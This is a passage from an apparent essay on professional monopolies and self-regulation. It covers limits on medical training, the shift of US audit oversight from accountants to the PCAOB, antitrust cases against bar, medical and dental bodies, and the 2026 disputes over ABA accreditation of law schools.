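Medical students needed to learn chemistry and to see patients before they practised, so these requirements were plainly relevant to protecting patients. But the number of new graduates each year fell by far more than closing the worst schools would explain. The lowest-rated schools, class C, made up about a quarter of all medical schools in 1913 but had only 10 per cent of the students, and the number of graduates fell by almost another third by 1921. Much of that reduction must have come from stricter entry requirements at better schools, or from the war. Moehling and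 colleagues estimate that requiring two years of college reduced a school's enrolment by 33 per cent and its number of graduates by 21 per cent.

The surviving schools could in principle have grown to replace the ones that closed. Defenders of the reformers can argue that expansion had to be slow because good teaching was expensive and qualified teachers were scarce. That defence is reasonable for 1915 but weaker for later decades, and it does not excuse the limits on women. When Northwestern began to admit women again in 1926, it took four a year alongside 100 men, because students dissected bodies in teams of four and the university thought mixed teams would be unseemly. The quota did nothing for patients and probably kept out better students than some of those admitted.

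The reform also spared doctors already in practice. Boards turned away new applicants from the worst schools, but Andrews's directories show that most established doctors from those schools kept practicing. By the test set out earlier, this is evidence of self-interest. It was also a practical compromise, because the Council needed the support of doctors who had trained at the schools it was condemning.

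### Training places today

American medicine still limits how many people it trains. A student needs a place at a medical school and then a residency, a period of supervised practice in a hospital. Harris Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, describes a working paper by the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson on the effects of these limits. Between 1980 and 2025 the American population grew by 50 per cent and the number of people over 64 by 140 per cent, while medical school places grew by 34 per cent over roughly the same period. This works out at about 11 per cent fewer places per person and 44 per cent fewer per person over 64. The number of doctors per person still rose by 0.8 per cent a year between 2000 and 2022, but only about half as fast as in other developed countries.

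The limits are tightest in the highest-paid specialties. In an ordinary labour market, high pay would attract more people into dermatology or orthopaedic surgery until the pay fell. But the number of residencies in each specialty is fixed, so more applicants means more rejections. More than 20 per cent of American graduates who apply only to the best-paid specialties fail to get a place. *Who controls the flow of physicians into medicine?*, a trade report on the same paper in Becker's ASC Review, summarises the paper as arguing that regulatory gatekeepers have shaped this system more than market forces have.

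Doctors who trained abroad could add to the supply without taking up places in American medical schools. Licensing requirements keep many of them from practicing in the United States, and Chen (2025), in *Quality and Location Choice of Immigrant Doctors*, notes that the common justification is protecting quality, much as it was in 1910. To test that justification, governments need to compare how patients fare under doctors trained in different places, which they can now do with insurance and hospital records that nobody had in Flexner's time.

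Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have taken on some of doctors' work. Primary care, the first point of contact for most patients, pays less than the specialties and attracts fewer new doctors. At one leading medical school only 14 per cent of graduates entered primary care residencies, although about 30 per cent of practising doctors work in those fields. Gottlieb and Nicholson think the growth of these two occupations is a main reason the doctor shortage has been less severe than experts predicted. According to Harris Public Policy, government forecasters expect employment of nurse practitioners to grow by 45 per cent, and of physician assistants by 31 per cent, by 2030.

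## Disciplining one's own members: how accountants lost control of audit oversight

American doctors controlled who could train and who could practise, and they judged one another's mistakes. The accountants who audit American companies, which means independently checking their accounts, had similar power until 2002. Congress then gave much of that power to an outside board, but accountants kept their monopoly on audits.

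Under self-regulation, members of an occupation set its standards and discipline each other. The usual argument for this, as for putting practitioners on licensing boards, is that practitioners can judge each other's work better than outsiders can. Suppose an auditor signed a company's accounts without visiting one of its warehouses, which turned out to be empty. Another auditor can tell better than a judge whether she was careless or had good reason not to go.

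Suppose an auditor fails to notice that a client's warehouse is empty, and an auditor from another firm reviews her work. He has reasons to be lenient. Her firm may review his next year. His report could help investors who are suing her, and he knows he might one day be in her position. If newspapers report her mistake, people may trust his audits less too. But once the scandal is public, he and his colleagues can protect their reputation by expelling her, so self-regulators tend to act late, after outsiders have found the problem.

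### How accountants came to review each other

Investors needed auditors once they no longer ran the companies they owned. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern auditing to a British law of 1844 that required directors to give investors audited accounts. In the United States, after the stock market crash of 1929, the Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. Rules under a 1934 law extended this requirement to annual reports. States already licensed accountants, so the federal laws in effect guaranteed them customers.

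The 1934 law also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The SEC could have written detailed auditing rules itself, but it mostly left them to the accountants' national institute, now the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The institute began issuing auditing standards in 1939, after a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had not checked that its inventory existed.

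In 1977, after more corporate scandals and criticism in Congress, the institute set up a peer review programme. Every three years, another firm examined each member firm's controls on audit quality. Critics complained that no large firm ever failed. A Public Oversight Board monitored the programme, but the firms funded the board. When the board planned special reviews of auditors' independence in 2000, the institute's section for these firms refused to pay for them.

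### Enron and the problem of payment

An audit is meant to protect investors, but the company pays for it, and before 2002 its managers often chose the auditor in practice. An auditor who refused to approve the accounts could lose the client. Many companies also bought advice from their auditors, which gave the auditors more to lose. Enron, a Texas energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000.

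The main reply was that a large firm would never risk its reputation for one client. A federal appeals court accepted this in 1990, reasoning that a firm would lose far more by covering up a client's fraud than it could earn in fees. The argument is good for the firm as a whole but weaker for the partner in charge of the audit, whose career might depend on that client. Other partners could in principle watch him, but they also shared in the fees.

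Enron admitted in late 2001 that it had overstated its profits, and went bankrupt in December. Around the same time, Enron's auditor, Andersen, received a clean peer review from Deloitte, another of the five largest accounting firms. Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients left, and the firm had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

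Peer reviewers examined only a sample of audits, so a clean review did not mean that they had seen and approved Enron's accounts, and investors could learn very little from it.

WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, disclosed a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. In July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies.

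### What the accountants lost and what they kept

| Function | Before 2002 | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Writing auditing standards for public companies | The accountants' institute | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval |
| Checking firms' work | Other accounting firms | PCAOB inspectors |
| Disciplining auditors | The institute, state boards and the SEC | The PCAOB as well |
| Licensing individuals | State boards | State boards |
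| Signing audits | Licensed accountants | Licensed accountants, in firms registered with the PCAOB |
| Paying for audits | The audited company | The audited company |

The PCAOB can refuse to register a firm or strike it off, so registration works more like a second licence, held by the firm, than like the registration Friedman described.

The scandal ended the profession's self-regulation but also brought it new work. The Act left the accountants' reserved work intact and required auditors of public companies to report on the controls that these companies use to prevent errors in their accounts.

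The outcomes differed partly because the two powers had different legal bases. The law required companies to hire accountants, and nobody else was ready to replace them. Self-regulation rested largely on the SEC's willingness to leave discipline to the profession. In Weber's terms, the accountants had never fully appropriated self-regulation as a right, so Congress could take it away without changing who did the audits.

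Most of the outsiders who took over audit oversight are accountants. Only two of the PCAOB's five board members may be, or have been, certified public accountants, but its inspectors need to understand the work. In 2025 the board had 480 inspectors with an average of 22 years' experience, including ten in public accounting, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's Dutch report *Amerikaanse accountancytoezichthouder laat zich niet zonder slag of stoot opheffen* (2025). But these accountants work for the board, so they do not have to worry that a firm they criticise will inspect them next year.

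An inspector may want to work later for a firm she inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB employees, two of whom went to work for KPMG. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and over cheating in its internal training exams.

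The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced the conflict of interest created when companies pay their own auditors, but did not remove it. The Act barred auditors from selling many kinds of advice to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, though the money still comes from the company.

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, who cannot withhold it if they dislike an inspection report. Congress could have paid auditors the same way and had a public body choose them. Any similar board for AI auditors would face the same choice about who pays and selects the auditors. Mökander notes that the big accounting firms already sell audits of AI systems.

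### Did inspection improve audits?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably drove many small audit firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left after the Act. These firms were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and they got worse reports from reviewers and inspectors.

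DeFond and Lennox also followed the clients to their next auditors. The new auditors were more likely to issue a going concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections improve audits by giving bad auditors a reason to leave.

Part of this evidence is weak. A firm that planned to stop auditing public companies had little reason to comply with the PCAOB's rules, so its violations may show only that it was leaving. The increase in warnings is an improvement only if the companies were in trouble, and auditors in general had reason to be more cautious after Enron. The peer review reports are better evidence, and they also suggest that peer review could identify weak small firms, even though it had done little to remove them.

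Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, tested the same claim using clients' accounts. They measured discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement, such as their estimate of how many customers will pay. They also measured how likely clients were to restate their accounts, or correct them after publication. By these measures, the small firms that left were no worse than the small firms that took over their clients.

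Both studies could be right, since a firm can do sloppy work for a client whose accounts happen to be accurate. But investors care mostly about whether the accounts are accurate, so the second result makes it doubtful that the departures helped them much.

Inspection may have improved the work of the firms that stayed. Research on the whole suggests that it did, according to *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*, a post on the blog of the data company Audit Analytics. The post discusses a paper by Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff, who studied foreign firms that the board inspects and found that they gained market share from uninspected firms in the same country. This suggests that clients or their investors value inspection, though they could value the reassurance even if the audits were no better.

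The PCAOB's own results seem to show a large improvement. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. The share for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) notes that inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these rates do not describe all audits. The rates could also change if inspectors chose audits differently.

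CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the last figure. Improvement usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but here it sped up. The earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 or 17 per cent, depending on the starting year. The board also celebrated the 2024 results with a press release and a staff study, but offered no such explanation for the much bigger fall in 2025. This raises the suspicion that inspectors became more lenient, but doesn't prove it.

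The audit industry thinks the rates exaggerate the harm. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. That is only partly reassuring, because a restatement happens only if somebody finds the error. Poor audits also often reach the right answer. An auditor who never visits a warehouse will usually be right that the stock is there, since most warehouses hold what the company reports.

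### Did oversight concentrate the market?

The largest accounting firms had mostly finished merging before the PCAOB existed. There were eight in the 1980s, six after two mergers in 1989, five after another in 1998, and four after Andersen collapsed. PCAOB inspections began in 2003, so they cannot explain this consolidation.

Inspections may have made it harder for smaller firms to catch up with larger ones. Suppose preparing for inspection costs a firm $60,000, and each public client pays $100,000 for its audit. A firm with four such clients spends 15 per cent of those fees on preparation, while a firm with 80 spends less than 1 per cent. The board allows for this by inspecting smaller firms every three years, and those with more than 100 public clients every year.

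Published results could also push clients towards the Big Four. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms in the 2025 inspections, had deficiency rates of 34 and 33 per cent. A director comparing those figures with 8 per cent has a good reason to choose a larger firm. Such a switch would be an intended effect of inspection, but it would still leave the market more concentrated. However, the 600 firms that left had few public clients each, and some of those clients went to other small firms. The evidence is stronger for a loss of small auditors than for a larger Big Four share.

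Concentration in the audit market also weakens discipline by outsiders. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of good behaviour instead of taking the firm to trial, and many observers thought they feared that a trial would reduce the four large audit firms to three.

### The attempt to abolish the board

In April 2025 a US House committee approved a plan to close the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC within a year. TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025) follows the plan through Congress. The plan became part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May.

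SEC chairman Paul Atkins thought the SEC could do the PCAOB's work if it got the funding and could bring over the board's staff, according to Accounting Today's *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*. A group of former PCAOB officials doubted it. The board's chair, Erica Williams, warned that inspections could fall years behind. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, often under agreements that took years to negotiate and would not transfer automatically to the SEC.

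The plan failed on a point of procedure. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but its Byrd rule excludes provisions that are not really about the budget. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, decided that this provision changed policy, so it would need 60 of the 100 votes. Flook (2025) observed in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* that this was almost certainly out of reach.

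Merging the PCAOB into the SEC would not have restored self-regulation, since the SEC is also outside the profession. The accountants' institute did not publicly ask for self-regulation. Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* quotes the institute's support for "healthy oversight" of firms that audit listed companies.

The government has changed the board by other means since then. In January 2026 the SEC approved a board budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent (SEC, 2026). A week later it appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had retired from EY in 2019 after 40 years (SEC, 2026). The compulsory fee protects the board from the companies that pay it, but not from the SEC, which approves its budget and appoints its members.

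Under Logothetis, the board wants inspectors to focus more on each firm's quality control system. The Big Four support this, according to *PCAOB set to consider draft strategic plan as stakeholders push competing priorities* (Ho, 2026). They can argue that a good system improves every audit, while inspectors can open only a few files. The board's investor advisers worry that inspectors will read fewer files and publish fewer findings, and they want firms to prove first that their systems work. Their caution seems justified, because peer review also focused on firms' systems and gave Andersen's system a clean report.

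The board has made other changes that the firms may welcome. In June it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Cohn reported in August that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The board has also recruited practitioners from accounting firms to a council that advises on inspections, though investors and academics could apply too.

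Enforcement has moved partly to the SEC. Bracewell's *The SEC's Mixed Message* (2026) describes a new SEC unit, announced in August, to pursue misconduct by accountants and auditors. The law requires the PCAOB to keep its cases secret until they end, which gives the SEC an advantage. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has said firms drag out PCAOB cases to delay publicity.

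The PCAOB still disciplines auditors. In November it divided its enforcement staff into five units, one of which covers the use of "superintelligence" in audits, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*. The same month it approved a plan through 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, about an eighth less than its 2025 budget. The SEC still has to approve the 2027 budget. Neither the failed bill nor the new plan would let anyone but licensed accountants sign a public company's audit.

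## Opening a profession through competition law

Congress passed a new law to take audit oversight away from accountants. American courts have weakened other professional monopolies with the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, such as price fixing by rival companies. Lawyers who agree on a minimum fee are doing much the same thing, but the professions mostly escaped the act for 85 years.

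### Why the professions seemed exempt

The Sherman Act covers "trade or commerce", and many judges and lawyers assumed that a learned profession was neither. This resembled T. H. Marshall's idea that professionals are paid so that they can work. On this view, a doctor was not really selling anything, so she could not restrain trade. The Act also applies only to commerce that affects more than one state, and a doctor treating her neighbours seemed a local matter.

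Professional associations could also defend themselves by invoking the states that licensed their members. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin producer challenged a California programme that kept raisins off the market to raise their price. The Supreme Court decided that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to stop a state from restricting competition. After that, an association that regulated its members could claim to be carrying out the state's policy.

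The exemption was never secure. Also in 1943, the Supreme Court upheld the American Medical Association's criminal conviction for obstructing Group Health, a Washington organisation that employed doctors to treat members who paid a regular fee. The Court did not decide whether medicine was a trade, because Group Health was itself a business and obstructing it was illegal either way.

### Fees and advertising

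In 1971 Ruth and Lewis Goldfarb were buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia. They needed a search of the property's legal title to get a mortgage, and only a Virginia lawyer could do one. The lawyer they asked quoted the minimum in the county bar association's fee schedule, one per cent of the value of the house. They wrote to 36 other lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less. The Virginia State Bar, the agency that disciplined lawyers, had warned that habitually charging less than the minimums in such schedules could be misconduct.

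In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that selling legal services is commerce and that a minimum-fee schedule for lawyers was illegal. The State Bar's official status did not protect it, because no Virginia statute or court rule required minimum fees. The Court added that it might treat some professional practices differently from the same practices in business. Bar associations gave up their fee schedules, and later cases explored how much the treatment of professions should differ.

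Engineers tested this with a safety argument. Their national society's code of ethics prohibited members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would produce cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that a profession cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The ruling ended the most obvious use of Arrow's argument in court, so a profession that thinks competition endangers the public has to persuade a legislature instead.

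In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, brought a case against the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA's code of ethics restricted advertising and discouraged "contract practice", such as treating a group's members for a salary, if the terms undercut what other local doctors charged. The FTC ordered the AMA to stop imposing these restrictions, and an appeals court upheld most of the order. In 1982 the Supreme Court divided 4–4, which left the order in force without setting a precedent. Doctors could now advertise, and prepaid health plans could hire them more easily, though the AMA could still discipline members for deceptive advertisements. The AMA asked Congress to exempt the professions from the FTC's authority, without success.

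In 1982 the Court also considered limits that medical societies in Arizona had set on what their members could charge patients with certain insurance. By four votes to three, it treated the limits as ordinary price-fixing, although the doctors argued that they kept costs down.

The courts became more receptive to professional arguments in a 1999 case about the California Dental Association, which restricted its members' advertising about discounts and the quality of care. The FTC had condemned the restrictions after a brief analysis. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that a fuller analysis was needed, because patients find it hard to check a dentist's claims and some limits on advertising might help them. The association eventually won. So a profession can still defend a restriction by arguing that clients can't easily judge its services, if it can show that the restriction makes the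 market work better.

### Boycotts of rival occupations

Until 1983 the AMA considered it unethical for a doctor to associate with an "unscientific practitioner", and it classed chiropractic, which treats patients mainly by manipulating the spine, as an unscientific cult. Doctors who referred patients to chiropractors, or accepted referrals from them, risked their standing among colleagues. The AMA had set up a Committee on Quackery in 1963 to contain and eliminate chiropractic.

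Chester Wilk and four other chiropractors sued the AMA in 1976. A jury decided for the AMA, but an appeals court ordered a new trial, and in 1987 the judge found that the AMA had organised an illegal boycott. She would have accepted concern for patients as a defence if the AMA had proved, among other things, that its concern was objectively reasonable and that no less restrictive measure would have addressed it. The AMA failed to prove this. It could, for example, have published its criticisms of chiropractic without forbidding members to cooperate with chiropractors. The appeals court upheld her decision in 1990.

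The judge required the AMA to publish her order in its journal and send it to members. Hospitals and individual doctors remained free to avoid chiropractors if they decided independently. The ruling did not settle whether chiropractic worked. The AMA lost because it had coordinated its members' refusals, and it might have lost even if all its criticisms of chiropractors had been correct.

Psychologists used the same law against the psychoanalysts who had resolved in 1938 to train only doctors. The American Psychoanalytic Association's institutes generally did not train psychologists to treat patients, though they made a few exceptions for researchers. By the 1980s psychologists already practised therapy widely, but they wanted the training that carried the most prestige and brought the best referrals. Four of them sued the association, two New York institutes and the International Psychoanalytical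 Association in 1985, and the parties settled in 1988. The American association's institutes opened full clinical training to psychologists and other non-medical therapists. The international body agreed to consider recognising institutes outside the American association, which ended that association's control of international recognition in the United States.

A settlement is weaker evidence than a judgment, because no court decided whether the old policy was illegal. Some members of the association had also wanted to admit non-doctors before the suit. The threat of damages probably brought the change sooner, perhaps much sooner, than internal argument alone would have.

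### When a state's approval protects a restraint

These defendants were all private associations or acted without clear instructions from a state. The harder cases concern restraints that a state has approved, such as the advertising ban in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977). The State Bar disciplined two lawyers, John Bates and Van O'Steen, for advertising their fees in a newspaper. The Sherman Act did not help them, because the Arizona Supreme Court had adopted the ban. They won only because the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects truthful advertising.

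In 1980, in a case about wine prices, the Supreme Court set out a test for restraints on competition that a state leaves to others to carry out. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition, and it must actively supervise the people who apply that policy. How much of the test applies depends on who those people are.

| Who imposes the restraint | What immunity requires | Example |
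|---|---|---|
| A legislature, or a state supreme court making rules | Nothing more | Arizona's ban on lawyers' advertising |
| A local public body | A clear state policy | A Georgia hospital authority that bought a rival hospital |
| A private group | A clear state policy and active supervision | California wine producers who set resale prices |
| A state board controlled by practitioners | A clear state policy and active supervision | North Carolina's dental board |

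The hospital authority failed because, as the Court held unanimously in 2013, the general power Georgia had given it to buy hospitals did not show that the state wanted a local monopoly. The wine producers also failed, because California enforced their prices without reviewing them.

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) ended many lawyers' assumption that a licensing board, as a state agency, did not need supervision. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Under North Carolina law, only dentists could remove stains from teeth, but the law did not mention whitening. Dentists had offered whitening since the 1990s, and around 2003 salons and shopping-mall kiosks began to offer it for less.

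Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters ordering people to stop whitening teeth, some warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls, and the kiosks closed. The FTC found that the board had illegally restrained competition, and the board claimed immunity.

Both sides assumed that North Carolina had met the first half of the test by clearly expressing a policy of keeping unlicensed people out of dentistry, so the case depended on supervision. No official had reviewed the board's decisions to treat whitening as dentistry and to send letters. The board could have asked a judge to stop a kiosk, and someone with no income from whitening would then have decided whether the law covered it. Instead, it sent letters, which got the same result without any review.

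The Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. When active participants in a market control the board that regulates it, the board needs supervision, just as a private group would. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must have power to veto or change it, and must not be a participant in the market. It is not enough that an official might intervene.

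Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board's status as a state agency should have settled the case. North Carolina had created the board in 1879, before the Sherman Act, and the state dental society had elected its first members. Congress therefore knew, or could have known, that states used such boards. Alito also asked how courts would decide what counted as a controlling number of practitioners, which the majority did not answer. The majority's stronger point was that dentists have the same financial interest in excluding competitors whether they meet as a private society or as a state board.

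Without immunity, the board had to defend its conduct under competition law like anyone else, but that conduct was not automatically illegal. It had little defense for the letters it sent after complaints about price.

### How the states responded

A state can satisfy the ruling by supervising its boards or by putting people from outside the occupation in control of them. Most states that changed their systems chose supervision. In 2015 Oklahoma's governor told boards to send certain licensing decisions to the attorney general for review. Georgia gave its governor power to approve or reject boards' rules in 2016, and Mississippi set up a commission of elected officials with similar powers in 2017. Few states gave outsiders a majority, perhaps because boards depend on members' expertise. A state that created a board of AI auditors would face the same choice.

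The ruling also gave excluded companies a way to sue. The Texas Medical Board had adopted a rule restricting doctors from prescribing by telephone to patients they had not met in person. Teladoc, a company that arranges telephone consultations with doctors, sued, and in December 2015 a federal judge rejected the board's claim of immunity and let the case proceed. Texas changed its law in 2017 to allow more remote treatment, and Teladoc dropped the suit.

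Supervision can also make a restraint more secure. An attorney general who reviews a dental rule may defer to dentists, as lay board members often do. If the attorney general approves the rule after a careful but mistaken review, competition law no longer applies to it.

### The law schools

The main case in progress concerns the accreditation of law schools. Most state supreme courts have long required applicants for the bar examination to hold a degree from a school approved by the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA adopted its first standards for legal education in 1921, according to FindLaw, and a council within the association now decides which schools to approve.

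The Justice Department sued the ABA in 1995, alleging that legal academics had captured law school accreditation and used it for their own benefit. Accreditors had pressed schools to match the salaries their competitors paid, refused to approve for-profit schools, and restricted transfers from schools with only state approval. The ABA settled, and a court order ended these practices and limited the share of law school deans and teachers on the bodies that made accreditation decisions. In 2006 the ABA admitted breaking parts of the order and paid $185,000 towards the government's costs.

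Allowing profit-making schools did not obviously help students. Some won approval and then recruited many weak students. One of them, Charlotte School of Law in North Carolina, closed in 2017 after its students lost access to federal loans. The old ban had protected established schools from competition, but it had also kept out some schools that would have served students badly.

The 1995 suit left the ABA's monopoly in place. An unaccredited school in Massachusetts learned why when an appeals court ruled on its own case in 1997. The court held that the school's main injury, its graduates' exclusion from bar examinations, came from the states' rules. Those rules were immune from antitrust liability, and so was the ABA's effort to persuade states to adopt them. Only the state courts could end their reliance on the ABA.

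Texas was the first to do so. Its supreme court approved law schools until 1983, then left the job to the ABA. It took the power back in January 2026 with its *Final Approval of Amendments to Rule 1*. A school on the court's list has to keep meeting only four ABA standards, which cover bar examination results, entrants' previous education, admission tests and disclosure to the public. Losing ABA approval will not by itself remove a school from the list. But the initial list contained only schools that already qualified, and the court left the procedure for adding others to be worked out later.

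FTC staff supported such changes with an argument much like Friedman's. They wrote to Tennessee's supreme court that the ABA's standards impose an elitist model of education, which raises the cost of legal education, limits the number of lawyers and so benefits the lawyers who dominate the ABA. The FTC could only write letters, because a state supreme court that sets admission rules is immune from antitrust law.

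Opponents of the change have a reasonable case. Texas Public Radio's *Texas becomes first state to end American Bar Association oversight* (2026) reports that deans of eight of the ten ABA-approved law schools in Texas opposed it, arguing that it would raise costs and make it harder for lawyers to move between states. A student who trains in Texas and later moves to Ohio benefits if both states accept the same approval. The Texas court wants to preserve this portability, but it cannot control what Ohio accepts.

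Competition was one motive, and opposition to the ABA's diversity standard was another. The standard required schools to show a commitment to diversity, which the Trump administration and many Republican officials considered discriminatory. *Texas' chief justice-elect wants to bring back ABA accreditation* (Hill, 2026) describes the Texas decision as largely a protest against the standard. The council suspended it in 2025 and repealed it in September 2026 by ten votes to six, after the ABA's House of Delegates had voted against the repeal (*ABA Law School Accrediting Arm Repeals Diversity Standard*, Law360, 2026). If that description is right, the repeal should have removed much of the objection, yet later that month the Texas attorney general began investigating the ABA for anticompetitive conduct (*Texas AG opens probe into American Bar Association's accreditation practices*, Rains, 2026).

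Florida's supreme court followed Texas nine days later, by five votes to one (*In re*, 2026). Since October 2026 it has accepted any law school accreditor that the federal Department of Education recognises, and any general university accreditor that both the department and the court approve. The ABA's council is still the only recognised accreditor of law schools, and the court's advisers found that none of the seven general accreditors they considered appeared to have standards for law schools. Justice Jorge Labarga, dissenting, thought a successor would need decades to match the ABA's experience of Florida's schools. Marcus reported in October that the state had no backup plan (*Florida Supreme Court bumped ‘woke’ ABA from huge role in Bar admissions*, 2026).

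The remaining states are divided. Hill reports that several other Republican-leaning courts, including Alabama's, have made similar moves. Tennessee's court kept the ABA but was open to approving other accreditors later, so reports of its decision differ. The College Fix's *Tennessee becomes 5th state to end ABA’s law school accreditation monopoly* (2026) counted Tennessee among the states that had broken away, whereas Cueto's *Tenn. High Court Keeps ABA As Law School Accreditor* (2026) reported that the court had declined to drop the ABA. The state chief justices' national conference is also examining the question, according to Marbut's *U.S. follows Florida evaluating law school accreditation* (2026).

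Texas may reverse its break with the ABA. In November voters elected four Democrats to its supreme court, including a new chief justice, Maggie Ellis, who wants to reconsider the decision. A monopoly that depends on a court's rule can end or return when the judges change, without any new evidence about how well law schools teach.

The federal government may act first. In August, Education Department staff recommended that the department stop recognising the ABA's council, partly because they thought it was not independent enough of the ABA. A federal advisory panel then split 8–8 in two votes and made no recommendation, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Federal advisory panel dodges decision on ABA's accreditation arm*. Nicholas Kent, the department's under secretary, has until 23 December to decide, and the council could appeal or sue.

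Losing federal recognition would not stop the council from accrediting schools, and states could still rely on its accreditation. Only five of the nearly 200 institutions it accredits depend on it for access to federal student aid, and *Some Law Schools Avoid Budget 'Death Knell' In ABA Fight* (Cueto, 2026) reports that another accreditor has now recognised three of them. Veterans would lose more, because their education benefits cover only law schools that a federally recognised legal accreditor has approved. *ABA Accreditation Decision Could Hurt Student Veterans* (Blake, 2026) therefore reports experts' warnings that no law school would qualify.

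Florida's new rule accepts a law school accreditor only if the Education Department recognises it. If Kent ends the ABA's recognition, the rule as worded would exclude future graduates of schools with only ABA approval from the bar examination, unless the court amends it. The court probably did not intend this, since it promised that graduates of ABA-accredited schools would stay eligible. Texas avoided this problem by keeping its own list.

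### What competition law cannot reach

A state can restrict competition, within constitutional limits, if its legislature enacts the restriction or its officials properly supervise it. In Connecticut, the dental commission decided that only dentists could shine a whitening lamp into a customer's mouth. A whitening company challenged the rule under the Constitution, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld it. Two of the three judges thought that favouring dentists over their competitors would have been a legitimate purpose by itself. The service was much the same in North Carolina, but the dental board there had acted through letters that the state did not supervise, so its restriction could be challenged under competition law.

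Congress can also exempt a restraint from competition law after a suit has begun. Trainee doctors sued in 2002 over the national system that matches them with hospitals, claiming that it held down their pay and kept their hours long. In 2004 Congress exempted such matching programmes from the antitrust laws, and the suit failed.

Competition law also cannot remove authority that rests on reputation, because a court can forbid the AMA to organise a boycott but cannot order a doctor to trust a chiropractor. Bria Riley, a Dallas lawyer, told Texas Public Radio for *Texas dropped ABA law school accreditation after 4 decades* (2026) that accreditation was a huge factor when she chose a law school, mainly because she doubted that an unaccredited one would prepare her for the bar examination. Nicholas Allard, dean of a newly accredited Florida law school, welcomed competition among accreditors and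 told Ebert, in *Florida Opens Bar Exam to Non-ABA Accredited Law Schools*, that the market would show how much applicants and employers value ABA approval.

The FTC and DOJ want to weaken the ABA, but they conceded in their letter that Tennessee had "no practical options to fully eliminate" its reliance on the association, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Respond to Supreme Court of Tennessee on Accreditation* (2026). A new federal rule should make it easier to start a rival. Duane Morris's *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026) explains that from July 2027 an accreditor will no longer need two years of accrediting decisions before it applies for recognition, though it must have accredited at least one school or programme before it is recognised. It will lose recognition if, two years later, no school or programme relies on it for access to federal funds.

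## Opening a profession by admitting rivals and lay people

Where competition law cannot help, outsiders who want to do reserved work have to change the law that reserves it or get the people who control the work to share it. England licensed another occupation to compete with its solicitors. American nurse practitioners have spent six decades asking states to free them from doctors' supervision. AIDS activists in the 1980s learned enough medical science to influence how researchers tested drugs.

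### England licenses a rival to the solicitor

When a house in England is sold, someone needs to check that the seller owns it, look for problems such as a planned road, and draw up the document that transfers it. Lawyers call this work conveyancing. From 1804, with few exceptions, only lawyers could charge for drawing up the transfer document. Buyers could do the work themselves or have a friend do it for free, but few wanted to risk a mistake with a house. By the 1970s conveyancing brought in close to half of solicitors' income.

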